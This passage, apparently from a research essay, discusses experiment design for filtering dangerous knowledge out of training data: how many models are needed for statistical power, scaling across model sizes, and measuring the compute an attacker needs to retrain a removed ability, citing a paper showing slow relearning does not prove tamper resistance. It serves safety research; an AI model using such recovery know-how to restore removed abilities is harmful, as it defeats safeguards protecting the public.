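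One model per training set would not be enough, for the same reason that Mink needed more than one class of each kind. Two models trained on the same text can differ somewhat in ability by chance. If scores typically vary by 2 points between such models, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% power would take about eight models per set, or 32 in all. That would be very expensive with large models, and small ones might find only the simplest flaws. The protein researchers trained models of several sizes at different levels of filtering, and a security experiment could do the same to see whether the loss in defensive performance grows or shrinks with model size.

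They also measured how much computing it takes to bring a removed ability back, which developers could use to estimate how long a filter might delay an attacker. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that rearranging some of an unfiltered model's parameters, without changing its answers, could make it slower to retrain than a filtered one. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing, so the researchers should test recovery with more than one method.
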